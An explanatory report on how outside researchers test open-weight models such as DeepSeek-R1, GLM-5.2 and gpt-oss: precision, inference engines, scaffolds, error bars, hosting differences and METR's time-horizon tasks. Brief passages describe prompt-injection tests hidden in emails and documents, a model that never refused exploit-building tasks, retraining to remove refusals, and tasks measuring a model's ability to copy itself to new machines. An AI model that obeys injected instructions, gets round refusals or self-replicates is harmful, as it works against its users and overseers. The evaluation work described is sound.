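# How Outside Researchers Test and Reverse-Engineer Open-Weight AI Models

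## What is an open-weight model, and what did DeepSeek release with R1?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained weights, or parameters, anyone can download. Most of the well-known ones are language models, which take a piece of text and compute how likely each possible token (a word or part of a word) is to come next. They do this by combining the text with the weights, a very large set of numbers adjusted a little at a time during training until the predictions are good. The weights contain whatever the model has learned from its training data, so anyone with a copy of them and a powerful enough computer can run the complete model.

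University groups, non-profit evaluators, government institutes, companies and hobbyists use copies of open-weight models to test them without the developer's cooperation. They check published scores, look at what happens inside the network and train the model further. They rarely get the record of how the developer made the model. DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released on 20 January 2025, has drawn the most work of this kind.

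### What the download contains

PaddleNLP's *DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B Files* lists eight files for the smallest model in the R1 family. One of them, the 3.3-gigabyte file of weights, accounts for nearly all of the size. A 673-byte configuration file gives the shape of the network. The 6.7-megabyte tokenizer is the table for cutting text into tokens, and a small settings file holds the prompt format, the markers that separate the user's words from the model's reply. The rest is mostly a licence and a "read me" file that serves as the model card, which is the developer's own description of the model, with scores and instructions. A copy of the full R1's repository on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, shows much the same layout, except that the weights come in 163 parts.

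DeepSeek told users in R1's model card to put all instructions in the user's message and to average several runs when measuring performance. It also told them to force every reply to begin with the marker that opens the reasoning, because R1 sometimes skipped its reasoning and did worse. Testers who ignore this advice measure something slightly different from what DeepSeek measured.

DeepSeek (2025) released R1 under the permissive MIT licence and explicitly allowed others to train new models on its outputs. It built the smaller models in the family from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama models, which have their own licences.

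*DeepSeek R1*, a page in the OSAI Index, reports finding the model's weights but no training data, training code or datasheet describing the data. The index's academic editors grade AI models on openness item by item. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel and colleagues, 2025), one of the broadest studies of the model, describes R1's code as public. Both accounts can be right if "code" means the code for running the model, which DeepSeek did publish. Most releases also lack intermediate checkpoints (copies of the weights saved partway through training) and any record of failed runs. DeepSeek disclosed more about failures than most developers do. Its paper describes two approaches that did not work, but outsiders cannot rerun those experiments from the description alone.

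### What each level of access allows

The public can use most commercial models only through a chat page or a paid interface (an API), while the weights stay on the company's servers. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) examines what researchers can and cannot conclude with this kind of access.

A hosted model can change between tests. OpenAI updated GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between March and June 2023, and scores on a test of recognising prime numbers shifted by as much as 60%. Both of those GPT-3.5 versions are no longer available, so nobody can repeat the measurement. A downloaded file doesn't change, but it is still useful to note the date and keep a copy, because developers reuse names. DeepSeek later published a revised set of R1 weights, R1-0528, and the name customers used for R1 on its paid service came to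 refer to newer models.

Michaelov and colleagues also point out that a commercial product wraps the model in hidden instructions, filters and search tools, and a tester cannot tell which part produced a given answer. The product also returns almost nothing but text. In one of their examples, Marissa has forgotten her pillow on a camping trip and fills an old sweater with something, and a researcher wants to know whether the model gives "leaves" a higher probability than "water". A researcher with the weights can read off both probabilities, but one using a chat page can only ask the model, and its written answer may not match them.

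With a model's weights, researchers can read its output probabilities and record its activations, the intermediate numbers the network computes as it processes text. They can also alter the activations to see how the output changes, or retrain the model. If the developer has also published the base model, they can run both models and compare them to see which behaviors were present before the later training.

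A fully open model also comes with its training data, code and checkpoints. Michaelov and colleagues name Pythia, OLMo and SmolLM as the most open families. Researchers can search these models' training text for a test question, or track how an ability changes across checkpoints.

| What a tester wants to do | Paid interface | Open weights | Fully open model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test the same version a year later | Only while the company keeps it running | Yes | Yes |
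| Read the probability of any chosen word | Rarely | Yes | Yes |
| Record and alter activations | No | Yes | Yes |
| Retrain the model | Only as a service, on the company's terms | Yes | Yes |
| Run the base model | Rarely | If the developer published it | Yes |
| Search the training data for test questions | No | No | Yes |
| Compare stages of training | No | Only stages the developer published | Yes |

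### The models DeepSeek published

A base model has only had the first and largest phase of training, in which it learns to continue text. It will probably complete "The capital of France is" with "Paris", but it may well follow an exam question with another exam question. Developers use two further methods to make it useful. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate example answers, such as a maths problem with a worked solution. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own attempts, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. If it gets a sum right in five of sixteen attempts, training shifts the weights towards whatever it wrote in those five.

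A reasoning model is trained to write out long, step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers. On an equation, for instance, R1 may try one method, write "Wait", recheck a step and then state a result. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. R1 writes out thousands of solutions, and a smaller model learns from them to write in the same way.

DeepSeek built R1 from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model it had published in December 2024. R1 has 671 billion parameters, but only about 37 billion are active at a time because it is a "mixture of experts", a network divided into many parts of which only a few work on any one token. This keeps the computation per token fairly low, though the machine must still hold all 671 billion parameters in memory.

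In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1-Zero, R1 and six distilled models. The scores in the table come from the paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) and are self-reported, meaning that the developer measured them itself. AIME is an American mathematics competition for strong high-school students.

| Model | Starting point | Further training | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | V3-Base | Reinforcement learning only | 71.0% |
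| R1 | V3-Base | Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in four stages | 79.8% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Fine-tuning on R1's data | 28.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Fine-tuning on R1's data | 55.5% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Fine-tuning on R1's data | 50.4% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Qwen2.5-14B | Fine-tuning on R1's data | 69.7% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | Fine-tuning on R1's data | 72.6% |
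| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | Fine-tuning on R1's data | 70.0% |

### The training stages, as first published

To make the experimental model R1-Zero, DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to V3-Base, with no example solutions. The algorithm, GRPO, compares each answer with the model's other answers to the same question. The reward came from simple rules. A program checked the final answer for maths problems and ran tests for code, and the model also had to put its working between two markers. DeepSeek avoided using another neural network as the judge, reasoning that a model in long training tends to find ways to get high scores from such a judge without solving the problem. Over thousands of steps, the AIME score rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. The chains of thought grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, but they were hard to read and drifted between languages.

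DeepSeek built R1 to keep R1-Zero's reasoning ability while making its output easier to read. In a step it called the cold start, DeepSeek first fine-tuned V3-Base on "thousands" of long, readable chains of thought, some of which were R1-Zero outputs corrected by human annotators. It then ran a round of reinforcement learning like R1-Zero's, with an extra reward for staying in one language. This reward slightly reduced accuracy.

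DeepSeek then used the resulting model to write a large number of solutions, kept the correct and readable ones (about 600,000), and added about 200,000 examples of other tasks such as writing and translation. It went back to V3-Base and fine-tuned it on these 800,000 examples. The model from the first two stages, which DeepSeek did not release, therefore influenced R1 only through the text it wrote. A last round of reinforcement learning combined the rule-based rewards with learned models of human preference to make R1 more helpful and less harmful. DeepSeek fine-tuned the six distilled models on the same 800,000 examples, without reinforcement learning.

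This account is unusually full for a model of that strength, but DeepSeek kept the data private at every stage. It described the 14.8 trillion tokens behind V3-Base only in general terms, and it did not publish the problems used in reinforcement learning, the cold-start examples or the 800,000 samples, though it disclosed somewhat more about its training later in 2025. People filtered and corrected some of that data, so, as Marjanović and colleagues point out, humanlike phrasing in R1's chains of thought may come from the examples it imitated rather than from reinforcement learning.

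### Why R1 drew so much study

OpenAI had introduced the first strong reasoning model, o1, four months before DeepSeek released R1. Outsiders could see that o1 worked, but little else. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) announced that users would get a summary instead of the raw chain of thought. The company's reasons included "competitive advantage," user experience and the wish to keep an uncensored record for monitoring. In *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, the programmer Simon Willison found it frustrating that customers paid for reasoning tokens they could not read. OpenAI also kept the training recipe secret. It has since withdrawn o1-preview, the first public version, from its API, so outsiders can no longer check the early findings about that model.

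R1 reversed most of this at once. By DeepSeek's own figures, it matched o1 on mathematics (79.8% against 79.2% on AIME 2024), and anyone could download it, read its full reasoning and examine how it worked. Within days, a team at Hugging Face had begun a public project to replicate it (Fortune, 2025). The project's announcement, *Open-R1*, listed questions the release had left open, including how DeepSeek had put together its reasoning data and which training settings worked. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (Mercer, Spillard and Martin, 2025), from the Alan Turing Institute in London, asked more generally what researchers can learn from a released model about its development and the data behind it.

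### The vocabulary of testing

Language models usually pick each token partly at random, so a model can answer the same question correctly on one run and incorrectly on the next. Testers write pass@k for the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem one time in four, its pass@1 is 25% and its pass@4 is about 68%. DeepSeek's headline figures, such as 79.8%, are pass@1 scores averaged over many samples per question. Taking the majority answer across samples instead raised R1-Zero's AIME score from 71.0% to 86.7%.

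The result also depends on inference settings, the choices someone makes when running the model, such as the numerical precision of the weights, the prompt format, the token limit (32,768 in DeepSeek's tests) and the sampling temperature, which controls how random the choice of tokens is. For tasks with many steps, testers add a scaffold, software that lets the model use tools. A scaffold for programming might run the model's code, return the error message and let the model try again. Elicitation means trying to get a model's best performance through scaffolds, better prompts or extra training. One method that takes little effort is forcing R1 to start reasoning, as its model card advises.

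Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. The AIME 2024 questions were public months before DeepSeek released V3-Base, so they could be in the model's 14.8 trillion training tokens, which nobody outside the company can search. A held-out benchmark avoids this problem by using unpublished questions, such as new problems that an evaluator keeps on its own computers. Open weights help because the evaluator can run the test without sending the questions to anyone.

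Some evaluators also express a model's ability as a time horizon, meaning how long a human expert takes to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. For example, a model that succeeds on half of the tasks that take an expert an hour has a time horizon of one hour.

### Who the testers are, and what they can afford

*deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-R1*, from the developers of the widely used model-serving program vLLM, recommends running the full R1 on eight Nvidia H200 processors, or a version compressed to four bits per weight on four of the newer B200s. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H200* lists 2026 rental prices of $1.22 to $2.05 per processor per hour. At those prices, the eight-processor server costs roughly $10 to $16 an hour, or $7,000 to $12,000 for a month of continuous use. Retraining the model costs much more.

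Companies can afford to run R1. Goodfire, a firm that specialises in interpretability (working out what goes on inside a network), announced in *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* that it had trained the first sparse autoencoders on the full R1. Sparse autoencoders break activations down into simpler features, some of which a person can recognise and name. Because most independent researchers would struggle to run R1, Goodfire also shared a database of the text passages that activate each feature most strongly. Goodfire later reported recording 3 billion activations in one night from Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model with a trillion parameters.

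Non-profit evaluators such as METR, and government bodies such as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), mostly want to know what a model can do at its best on long or dangerous tasks, so they spend much of their money on scaffolds, repeated runs and human experts to compare the model against.

University groups tend to rent access by the token. Marjanović and colleagues queried the full 671-billion-parameter R1 through Together, a company that hosts open-weight models for paying users. At DeepSeek's own launch price of $2.19 per million output tokens, ten thousand answers of five thousand tokens each would cost only about $110. But the host chooses the hardware and precision, and usually returns only text. For access to a model's internal states, called activations, Michaelov and colleagues point academics to two publicly funded services, the National Deep Inference Fabric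 in the United States and a European counterpart, which offer it free for widely used models.

The other way to save money is to study a distilled model. DeepSeek's example command for the 32-billion-parameter version uses two processors, and the smallest version fits on an ordinary laptop. A group at Fudan University built sparse autoencoders for the 8-billion-parameter version, and anyone can browse them in Neuronpedia's *DeepSeek-R1-Dist-Llama-8B*. Mercer and colleagues note that some people even installed a distilled model on a Raspberry Pi, a computer the size of a bank card. It produced 1.2 tokens per second, so a five-thousand-token chain of thought would take over an hour.

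Hugging Face made *OpenR1-Distill-7B*, its own counterpart to DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter version, and published the fine-tuning data and logs. Even this model is open only from fine-tuning onwards, because it starts from a Qwen model whose original training data Alibaba has not released.

The distilled models need less hardware, but they are Qwen and Llama models trained to write like R1. They never went through R1's reinforcement learning, and the small ones are far weaker than R1. An experiment on the 8-billion-parameter version may well tell us something about R1, but somebody has to check the result on the full model. That check requires eight H200s, and for many published findings nobody has done it.

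## How do outsiders turn downloaded weights into a reliable score?

Two careful testers can get different scores from the same weights, because the score also depends on the inference settings, the serving software and the program that marks the answers. Testers therefore settle and record each of these choices, and check the whole set-up by trying to reproduce a score the developer has published.

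CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) is a well-documented example. Z.ai, a Beijing company formerly called Zhipu AI, released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers. Its report is dated 8 July.

### Precision and serving software

A tester first decides how precisely to store the weights. Rounding each weight from sixteen bits to eight or four, called quantization, saves memory and money but slightly changes its value. CAISI chose the eight-bit version (FP8) of GLM-5.2 because Z.ai seemed to serve that version to its customers.

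The effect of rounding is hard to predict. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, compared a four-bit copy of Alibaba's Qwen3-14B with the sixteen-bit original. The copy scored 0.7 points lower on MMLU (a general-knowledge test), 0.6 points higher on school mathematics and 3 points lower on programming, a difference of five problems out of 164. A four-bit Mistral model scored higher than its original on all three tests. Differences this small may be noise, so a tester who needs to know how rounding affects a copy has to test that copy on the relevant tasks.

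The tester then picks an inference engine, the software that loads the weights and generates text. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (Pape, Evertz and Schönherr, 2026) compared five engines and a reference implementation, using the same models, graphics card, prompts and precision. The temperature was zero, so each model always took its most likely next token. DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter distilled R1 solved 78.5% of GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school maths problems, on the reference implementation and 61.9% on Ollama, an engine popular with hobbyists.

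Two of Ollama's defaults explained most of that gap. It added an extra start-of-text token to the prompt, and it penalised repetition, which hurts a model that has to keep restating the numbers in a problem. Removing the token raised the score by 7 points, and switching off the penalty raised it by nearly 12.

Other differences have no such fix. Computers round after each arithmetic step, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and engines reorder the arithmetic for speed. When two tokens are almost tied, this small difference can change which one the model writes, and the rest of the answer may then change too. Single speed-related features of this kind raised or lowered the distilled R1's score on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, by up to 3.5 points.

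Readers often cannot find out which engine a study used. Pape and colleagues identified 9,018 papers from major conferences between 2023 and 2025 that ran open-weight models locally. Of the 2,257 that shared no code, only 36% named the engine.

### Prompt, temperature and length

Chat models do worse when a prompt isn't in the fixed template they were trained on. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) tested three prompt formats on small reasoning models. Models trained to follow instructions did best with a maths-specific request inside their own template, and consistently worse with the question alone.

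For its mathematics tests, CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai supplies with GLM-5.2's weights. The prompt specifies an explanation, then the exact answer on a labelled line, then a confidence score. Scores were 5-10% lower without it. A drop of that size would have moved GLM-5.2 from level with the four comparison models to last place on every maths test, if the other models' scores had stayed the same. CAISI does not explain the effect. A program can find a labelled answer more easily, so some of the gain may come from easier marking rather than better mathematics.

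Temperature also affects scores, which moved by as much as 15 points when Hochlehnert and colleagues varied it from 0 to 1. Higher temperatures tended to give better peak accuracy but less stable results. The researchers recommend finding the best temperature for each model and then keeping it fixed across tests. CAISI used Z.ai's recommended temperature, context length and output length, and set the model's thinking to its maximum.

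A length limit that is too low can ruin a score completely. Verma gave Qwen3-8B the GSM8K problems and changed only the number of tokens it could write:

| Token limit | Answers cut off | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100% | 0.08% |
| 256 | 59.2% | 51.55% |
| 512 | 3.0% | 92.04% |
| 1,024 | 0.2% | 93.18% |

Raising the limit further, to 4,096 tokens, brought no improvement. With its thinking mode on, the same model used up a 256-token limit before it reached an answer, and scored 8.4%. Testers can fix this by counting the answers that hit the limit and raising it until almost none do. For a model like R1 on competition problems, the limit has to be tens of thousands of tokens.

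### Scaffold and marking

For tests with many steps, CAISI used ReAct, a standard scaffold from the testing framework Inspect, in which the model reasons, calls a tool, reads the result and repeats. Each attempt also had a budget. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs to fix, the budget was 500,000 weighted tokens, with output tokens counting for far more than input tokens. CAISI notes that its SWE-bench scores tend to be lower than other testers' and attributes this to its system prompt, scaffold and budget.

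A model's score depends partly on its scaffold. *Harness-Bench* (2026) ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 tasks in seven scaffolds, and its score ranged from 54.5 to 68.8, though with so few tasks some of that range is chance. The best scaffold also depends on the model. Sol did about equally well in Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, but a sister model, GPT-5.6 Terra, scored 58.0 in Claude Code and 70.5 in Codex. Time limits also affect scores. In *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, Lambert reports that giving GPT-5.2 three to five times longer on Terminal-Bench 2, a test of command-line work, raised its score by 6 to 15 points. A low score may therefore only mean that the scaffold or time limit suited the model badly.

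A program has to find the answer in a model's reply before it can mark it, and the rule it uses can change the score. Verma generated one set of GSM8K answers and marked it with three plausible rules. Taking the last number in each reply gave a score of 90.4%, and taking the number after a required marker gave 87.9%. A looser rule that searched for phrases and equals signs gave 54.6%, because it often picked up a sum from the middle of the working.

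Some programs score multiple-choice tests by comparing the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" as the next token, without having the model write an answer. This can also produce a misleading score. When Verma used this method with a chat template, the next token was not reliably the answer letter, and a model that scored 75-77% under other methods scored 21%, slightly worse than guessing. Checking a few dozen marked answers by hand would catch either fault.

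### How much of a score is chance

Suppose a model gets 24 of 30 questions right, or 80%. If we treat the questions as a random sample from all the similar questions an examiner might have set, the standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance, is

√(p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.8 × 0.2 / 30) ≈ 0.073,

or about 7 points. The usual 95% range is roughly twice that on either side, from 66% to 94%. A second model that gets 25 right leads by 3 points, but the standard error of the difference between two independent scores is about 10 points. The lead shows very little. Getting the standard error of one score down to 1 point would take 1,600 questions.

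Two models' scores on the same test are not quite independent, since the models tend to get the same questions wrong. Comparing their results question by question can therefore narrow the uncertainty, although a 3-point lead on this test is still a difference of only one question. Pape and colleagues ask researchers to publish the result for every question to allow such comparisons.

Averaging the scores from repeated runs removes some of the error. Suppose the model always solves 20 of the 30 questions, never solves 2, and solves the other 8 half the time. Its long-run average is 80%. In a single run, luck on those 8 questions moves the score by about 4.7 points. Averaging 64 runs, as DeepSeek did, cuts this to 0.6 points. But a different set of 30 questions would have had a different mix of easy and hard ones, which adds about 5.6 points of uncertainty that repeated runs can't reduce. In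 total, 64 runs bring the standard error from 7.3 points down to 5.6.

The 5.6 points matter only to someone who wants to know how good the model is at competition mathematics, not just how it does on these exact 30 questions.

Readers therefore need to check which error a paper's "±" refers to. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) ran open-weight models at temperature zero and still got different outputs, because the server grouped up to 100 simultaneous requests differently each time. The paper specifies that its standard deviation covers only that variation, which leaves out the error from the choice of questions. CAISI reports GLM-5.2's GPQA Diamond score as 91.4 ± 2.0, and the formula above gives 2.0 for the test's 198 questions.

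Hochlehnert and colleagues ran nine small models with 20 random seeds (numbers that start the random choice of tokens) and found that scores on AIME 2024, which has 30 questions, varied by up to 15 points between runs. They recommend at least ten runs on tests this small. Over ten runs, DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model averaged 28.7%, close to the 28.9% DeepSeek reported.

Other researchers had mistaken that variation for improvement. Open-RS is a set of models made by training this distilled model further with reinforcement learning. Its developers reported gains of 10-15% on several maths tests, but Hochlehnert and colleagues found no statistically significant improvement. DeepScaleR, another model built the same way, did hold up in their tests, averaging 37.0%.

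They also ran the same models on five computing clusters, and average AIME scores differed by up to 8 points. Hardware may explain only part of this difference. Given how much single runs varied, the highest and lowest of five ten-run averages would typically differ by 4 or 5 points by chance alone.

Repeating a test won't reveal a fault that affects every run. Pape and colleagues ran each configuration with twelve seeds, and Ollama scored 61.87% with all twelve, so anyone who looked only at the spread would have thought the result unusually reliable.

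### Reproducing a published score

A tester needs an outside reference to find faults of that kind, and the developer's self-reported score is usually the only one available. CAISI reproduced Z.ai's results on GPQA Diamond and AIME 2026 before relying on its own set-up. The match makes a serious error in the template, settings or engine unlikely, and suggests that eight-bit rounding did little damage. It doesn't test the scaffold, because neither benchmark needs one. It also doesn't rule out contamination, which would raise both CAISI's and Z.ai's scores.

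Reproduction is harder when the developer has not described its set-up. OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, in August 2025. *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the smaller model scored 60.7% on SWE-bench Verified and 90.4% on AIME 2025 with tools, but OpenAI did not specify the tools or publish the scaffold. Outsiders got much lower results. The larger model scored 26% on the public SWE-bench leaderboard, compared with the 62.4% OpenAI had published.

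*In harmony with gpt-oss* (Mavrin, 2026) worked out the missing pieces from the model's behaviour. In the leaderboard logs, gpt-oss-120b had called a tool named "apply_patch" 860 times, although nobody had provided one. Mavrin guessed that the model had picked up this habit in training, so he gave the smaller model hundreds of prompts with no tools defined and recorded which tools it tried to call. Asking the model directly was less reliable, because it listed more than 170 tool names and had invented most of them. Mavrin kept only the listed tools that the model also called in practice, which were a command line and a few tools for listing, searching, reading and editing files.

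The other problem was the message format. OpenAI trained the models on its own format, Harmony, which most software translates into a more common one and back. *ReCUBE* (2026), a benchmark for writing code within large projects, reports about 25 format errors per task when gpt-oss-20b ran in an ordinary scaffold. Mavrin wrote a scaffold that uses Harmony directly.

| Test (gpt-oss-20b) | OpenAI | Mavrin | Mavrin's 95% range |
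|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, high reasoning | 60.7% | 60.4% | 56.2-64.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified, medium reasoning | 53.2% | 53.3% | 49.3-57.7% |
| AIME 2025 with tools, medium reasoning | 90.4% | 91.7% | 87.5-95.0% |

This is good evidence that OpenAI's figures were honest and that the poor results came from unsuitable scaffolds. The scores agree to within a fraction of a point partly by luck, since the ranges are about 8 points wide. In the high-reasoning test, Mavrin also kept restarting tasks on which the model ran out of room until it finished them, and it isn't known whether OpenAI did the same.

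### What CAISI found about GLM-5.2

CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, and about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. The table compares it with two newer closed models and includes standard errors.

| Benchmark | Task | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Build attacks on a browser engine | 21.4 ± 0.9 | 38.1 ± 1.1 | 40.7 ± 1.1 |
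| CTF Archive Diamond | Hacking puzzles | 39.3 ± 2.9 | 48.4 ± 3.0 | 70.5 ± 2.7 |
| PortBench | Rewrite programs in another language | 41.7 ± 4.5 | 60.7 ± 4.0 | 78.0 ± 2.6 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repair software faults | 75.3 ± 2.0 | 87.1 ± 1.5 | 81.0 ± 1.8 |
| FrontierScience | Science olympiad problems | 74.5 ± 3.1 | 79.5 ± 2.9 | 79.0 ± 2.9 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 91.4 ± 2.0 | 90.9 ± 2.0 | 95.5 ± 1.5 |
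| OTIS AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 98.6 ± 0.8 | 97.1 ± 1.2 | 100.0 ± 0.0 |

The mathematics and science scores are too close together, or too near the maximum, to distinguish the models with confidence. The clear gaps are in the hacking and software tests, where the model works through a scaffold for many steps. PortBench is the most informative of these tests because CAISI has never published it. The scaffold could still explain some of the difference.

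For the comparison with GPT-5.2, CAISI used item response theory, a method from school testing. It gives each model an ability θ and each question a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model succeeds with probability 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)). A model whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI fitted these numbers to the results of 35 models on 15 benchmarks, and scaled them so that 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten, which would raise a 50% chance to 91%. The method allows comparisons between models that took different tests, but it assumes that the same questions are hard for all models. A model that is strong in mathematics and weak at hacking gets a single score somewhere in between. CAISI also fitted the hacking results separately, and on those GLM-5.2 scored close to Claude Opus 4.6, which was released in February 2026.

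CAISI also tested the model's safeguards. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's openly malicious requests about cyberattacks, but it never refused on ten tasks that involved building working exploits. It answered sensitive biology questions more often than the US models did. CAISI also hid instructions in emails, calendar entries and documents to see whether they would take over the model while it worked as an assistant. None of the 31 attacks tested, all publicly known, succeeded. These results apply to the weights as published, and anyone who runs the model can retrain it to stop refusing.

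### When someone else runs the weights

Researchers who rent access from a hosting company leave most of these choices to the host. *compar:IA* (2026), on the French government's site for comparing chatbots, warns that some hosts may serve lower-precision copies without disclosing it, especially through OpenRouter, which forwards each request to one of many hosts. Researchers can specify which host OpenRouter uses. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026), a comparison of scaffolds, restricted its requests to the companies that had developed the models.

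In August 2025 the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis ran AIME 2025 on gpt-oss-120b 32 times at each of several hosts. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) recorded the median scores and an update a few days later.

| Host | First results | 20 August |
|---|---|---|
| Cerebras, Nebius, Fireworks, Deepinfra, Novita, Together | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| Parasail | 90.0% | 90.0% |
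| Groq | 86.7% | 93.3% |
| Amazon | 83.3% | 80.0% |
| Microsoft Azure | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| Google Vertex | Not listed | 83.3% |
| CompactifAI | 36.7% | Not listed |

CompactifAI sells heavily compressed models, which probably explains its result. At Azure, an old version of vLLM had run every request at "medium" reasoning effort, even when the customer had chosen "high". OpenAI's own scores for this model without tools are 80.0% at medium and 92.5% at high, almost exactly what Azure's customers got before and after the fix. Durner reports in *AI inference provider performance inconsistencies* that Amazon's service also trailed the leading hosts on other tests, by 6.3 points on GPQA Diamond and 4.9 on a test of following instructions.

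Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, began checking hosts itself with a program called *K2 Vendor Verifier*, which sends each host 4,000 requests and compares the replies with those from Moonshot's own service. It checks whether the model calls a tool in the same cases and whether the calls are in the right format. In November 2025, all of Kimi K2 Thinking's calls had the right format at Fireworks, but only about 85% did at Together and 83% at Chutes. Moonshot competes with these companies for customers, so it has an interest in the outcome, but it published the program and half the test requests so that others can repeat the check.

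vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, an engineer's account, explains how such failures happen. An earlier Kimi K2 model made only 218 successful tool calls on vLLM, against nearly 1,300 on Moonshot's service, mainly because vLLM left out the marker for the start of the model's reply. Without it, the model often continued the user's text. Fixing this and another template fault raised the count to about 1,000. Most of the remaining failures were calls to tools that the user had not offered. Moonshot's service blocks these calls with a component that is not included in the download, so Moonshot's own results depend on that component as well as the weights.

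Moonshot later wrote in *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* that many complaints about low scores were caused by wrong sampling settings, and it now enforces the correct temperature on its own service. Its newer set of checks takes about 15 hours on two eight-processor servers, and most customers won't do that much testing before trusting a host.

The best-known studies of R1 ran the model through hosting companies. Marjanović and colleagues used Together. METR's *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results* (2025) used an unnamed company, set the temperature to 1, and dropped about 3% of its runs because the connection kept timing out. When METR tested R1 again in June 2025, it used OpenRouter and a temperature of 0.6. CAISI avoided hosting companies when it tested GLM-5.2, and warns that they may give different results, particularly in tests of security and safeguards.

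Nobody can now check what those hosts were running, though that doesn't mean the R1 findings are wrong. A host's record with other models is not much help either. Together was among the best hosts for gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, but three months later it was among the worst for Kimi K2's tool calls.

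## What could R1 do, and where did it fail, when outsiders tested it?

R1, released in January 2025, did well on problems with short answers that a program can check. Outsiders who tested it on other work during 2025 found it much weaker at long computer tasks, written proofs and ignoring malicious instructions. Open-weight models have improved a great deal since R1's release. By April 2026, DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best models of any kind, according to the *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*. CAISI is part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

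### Long tasks at a command line

METR studies whether AI models could do dangerous work without help. In March 2025 it tested R1 on 76 tasks that require a model to type commands into a computer and react to the results. The tasks cover hacking, AI research, software engineering and the skills a model would need to copy itself to new machines and keep running there. They take a human expert between five minutes and eight hours each. METR keeps most of them private so that they don't end up in models' training data.

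The human times mostly came from paid experts working in the same environment as the model. The experts could also use a web browser but not AI. METR ignored their failed attempts and estimated the times for 18 tasks that needed expertise none of the experts had.

METR ran R1 in a scaffold called Triframe, which repeats one cycle until the task is done or the budget runs out. R1 first writes a plan. It then proposes three commands based on the plan and three without regard to it, which gives the scaffold a wider choice. R1 rates each of the six commands twice, from −2 to 2, and the scaffold runs the one with the highest average. R1 had no built-in way to call tools, so METR told it to write its commands as marked blocks of code. METR also removed R1's earlier chains of thought from the history it received at each step, because they were very long. These changes raised R1's performance on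 a separate set of practice tasks. Each attempt could use up to 8 million tokens and ten hours.

METR then fitted a logistic curve to the successes and failures. With task length on a logarithmic scale, the curve is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β),

where t is the time a human expert needs, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. It has the same shape as the curve CAISI used for GLM-5.2, with the length of the task in place of the difficulty of the question. When t equals h, the model succeeds half the time. METR also gave less weight to tasks that resemble one another, dividing each task's weight by the square root of the number in its group. Nine similar hacking tasks therefore count as much as three unrelated tasks.

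R1's time horizon came out at slightly over 35 minutes, and V3's at slightly under 33. (METR's earlier *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* had put V3's at 30 minutes, on a slightly different set of 83 tasks.) R1 did a little better than OpenAI's o1-preview and much worse than the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic released in October 2024.

METR tested R1's AI research ability separately, using six machine-learning problems from a test called RE-Bench. Each problem starts with working code that the model has to improve. The starting code scores 0, and a reference solution, on which an expert spent far more than eight hours, scores 1. Human experts averaged 0.64 after eight hours. METR gave R1 sixteen hours per problem, split into 32 half-hour attempts, and kept the best attempt. R1 scored at the 28th percentile of the human experts, about the same as o1 in one hour. V3 had reached the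 24th percentile in eight hours.

METR ran the RE-Bench tests through the hosting company Fireworks so that DeepSeek could not collect the problems as training data. A slow host leaves the model less time to work, but METR doubted that this explained R1's low score, because R1 divided its time between writing and running commands much as other models did.

### Why the small gain surprised METR

DeepSeek made R1 by training V3's base model to reason. In DeepSeek's own tests, R1 beat V3 by 30 percentage points on LiveCodeBench and by 38 on Codeforces, two tests of programming puzzles. OpenAI's o1-preview had also done far better than GPT-4o on METR's tasks. A gain of two or three minutes looked very small compared with either of these improvements.

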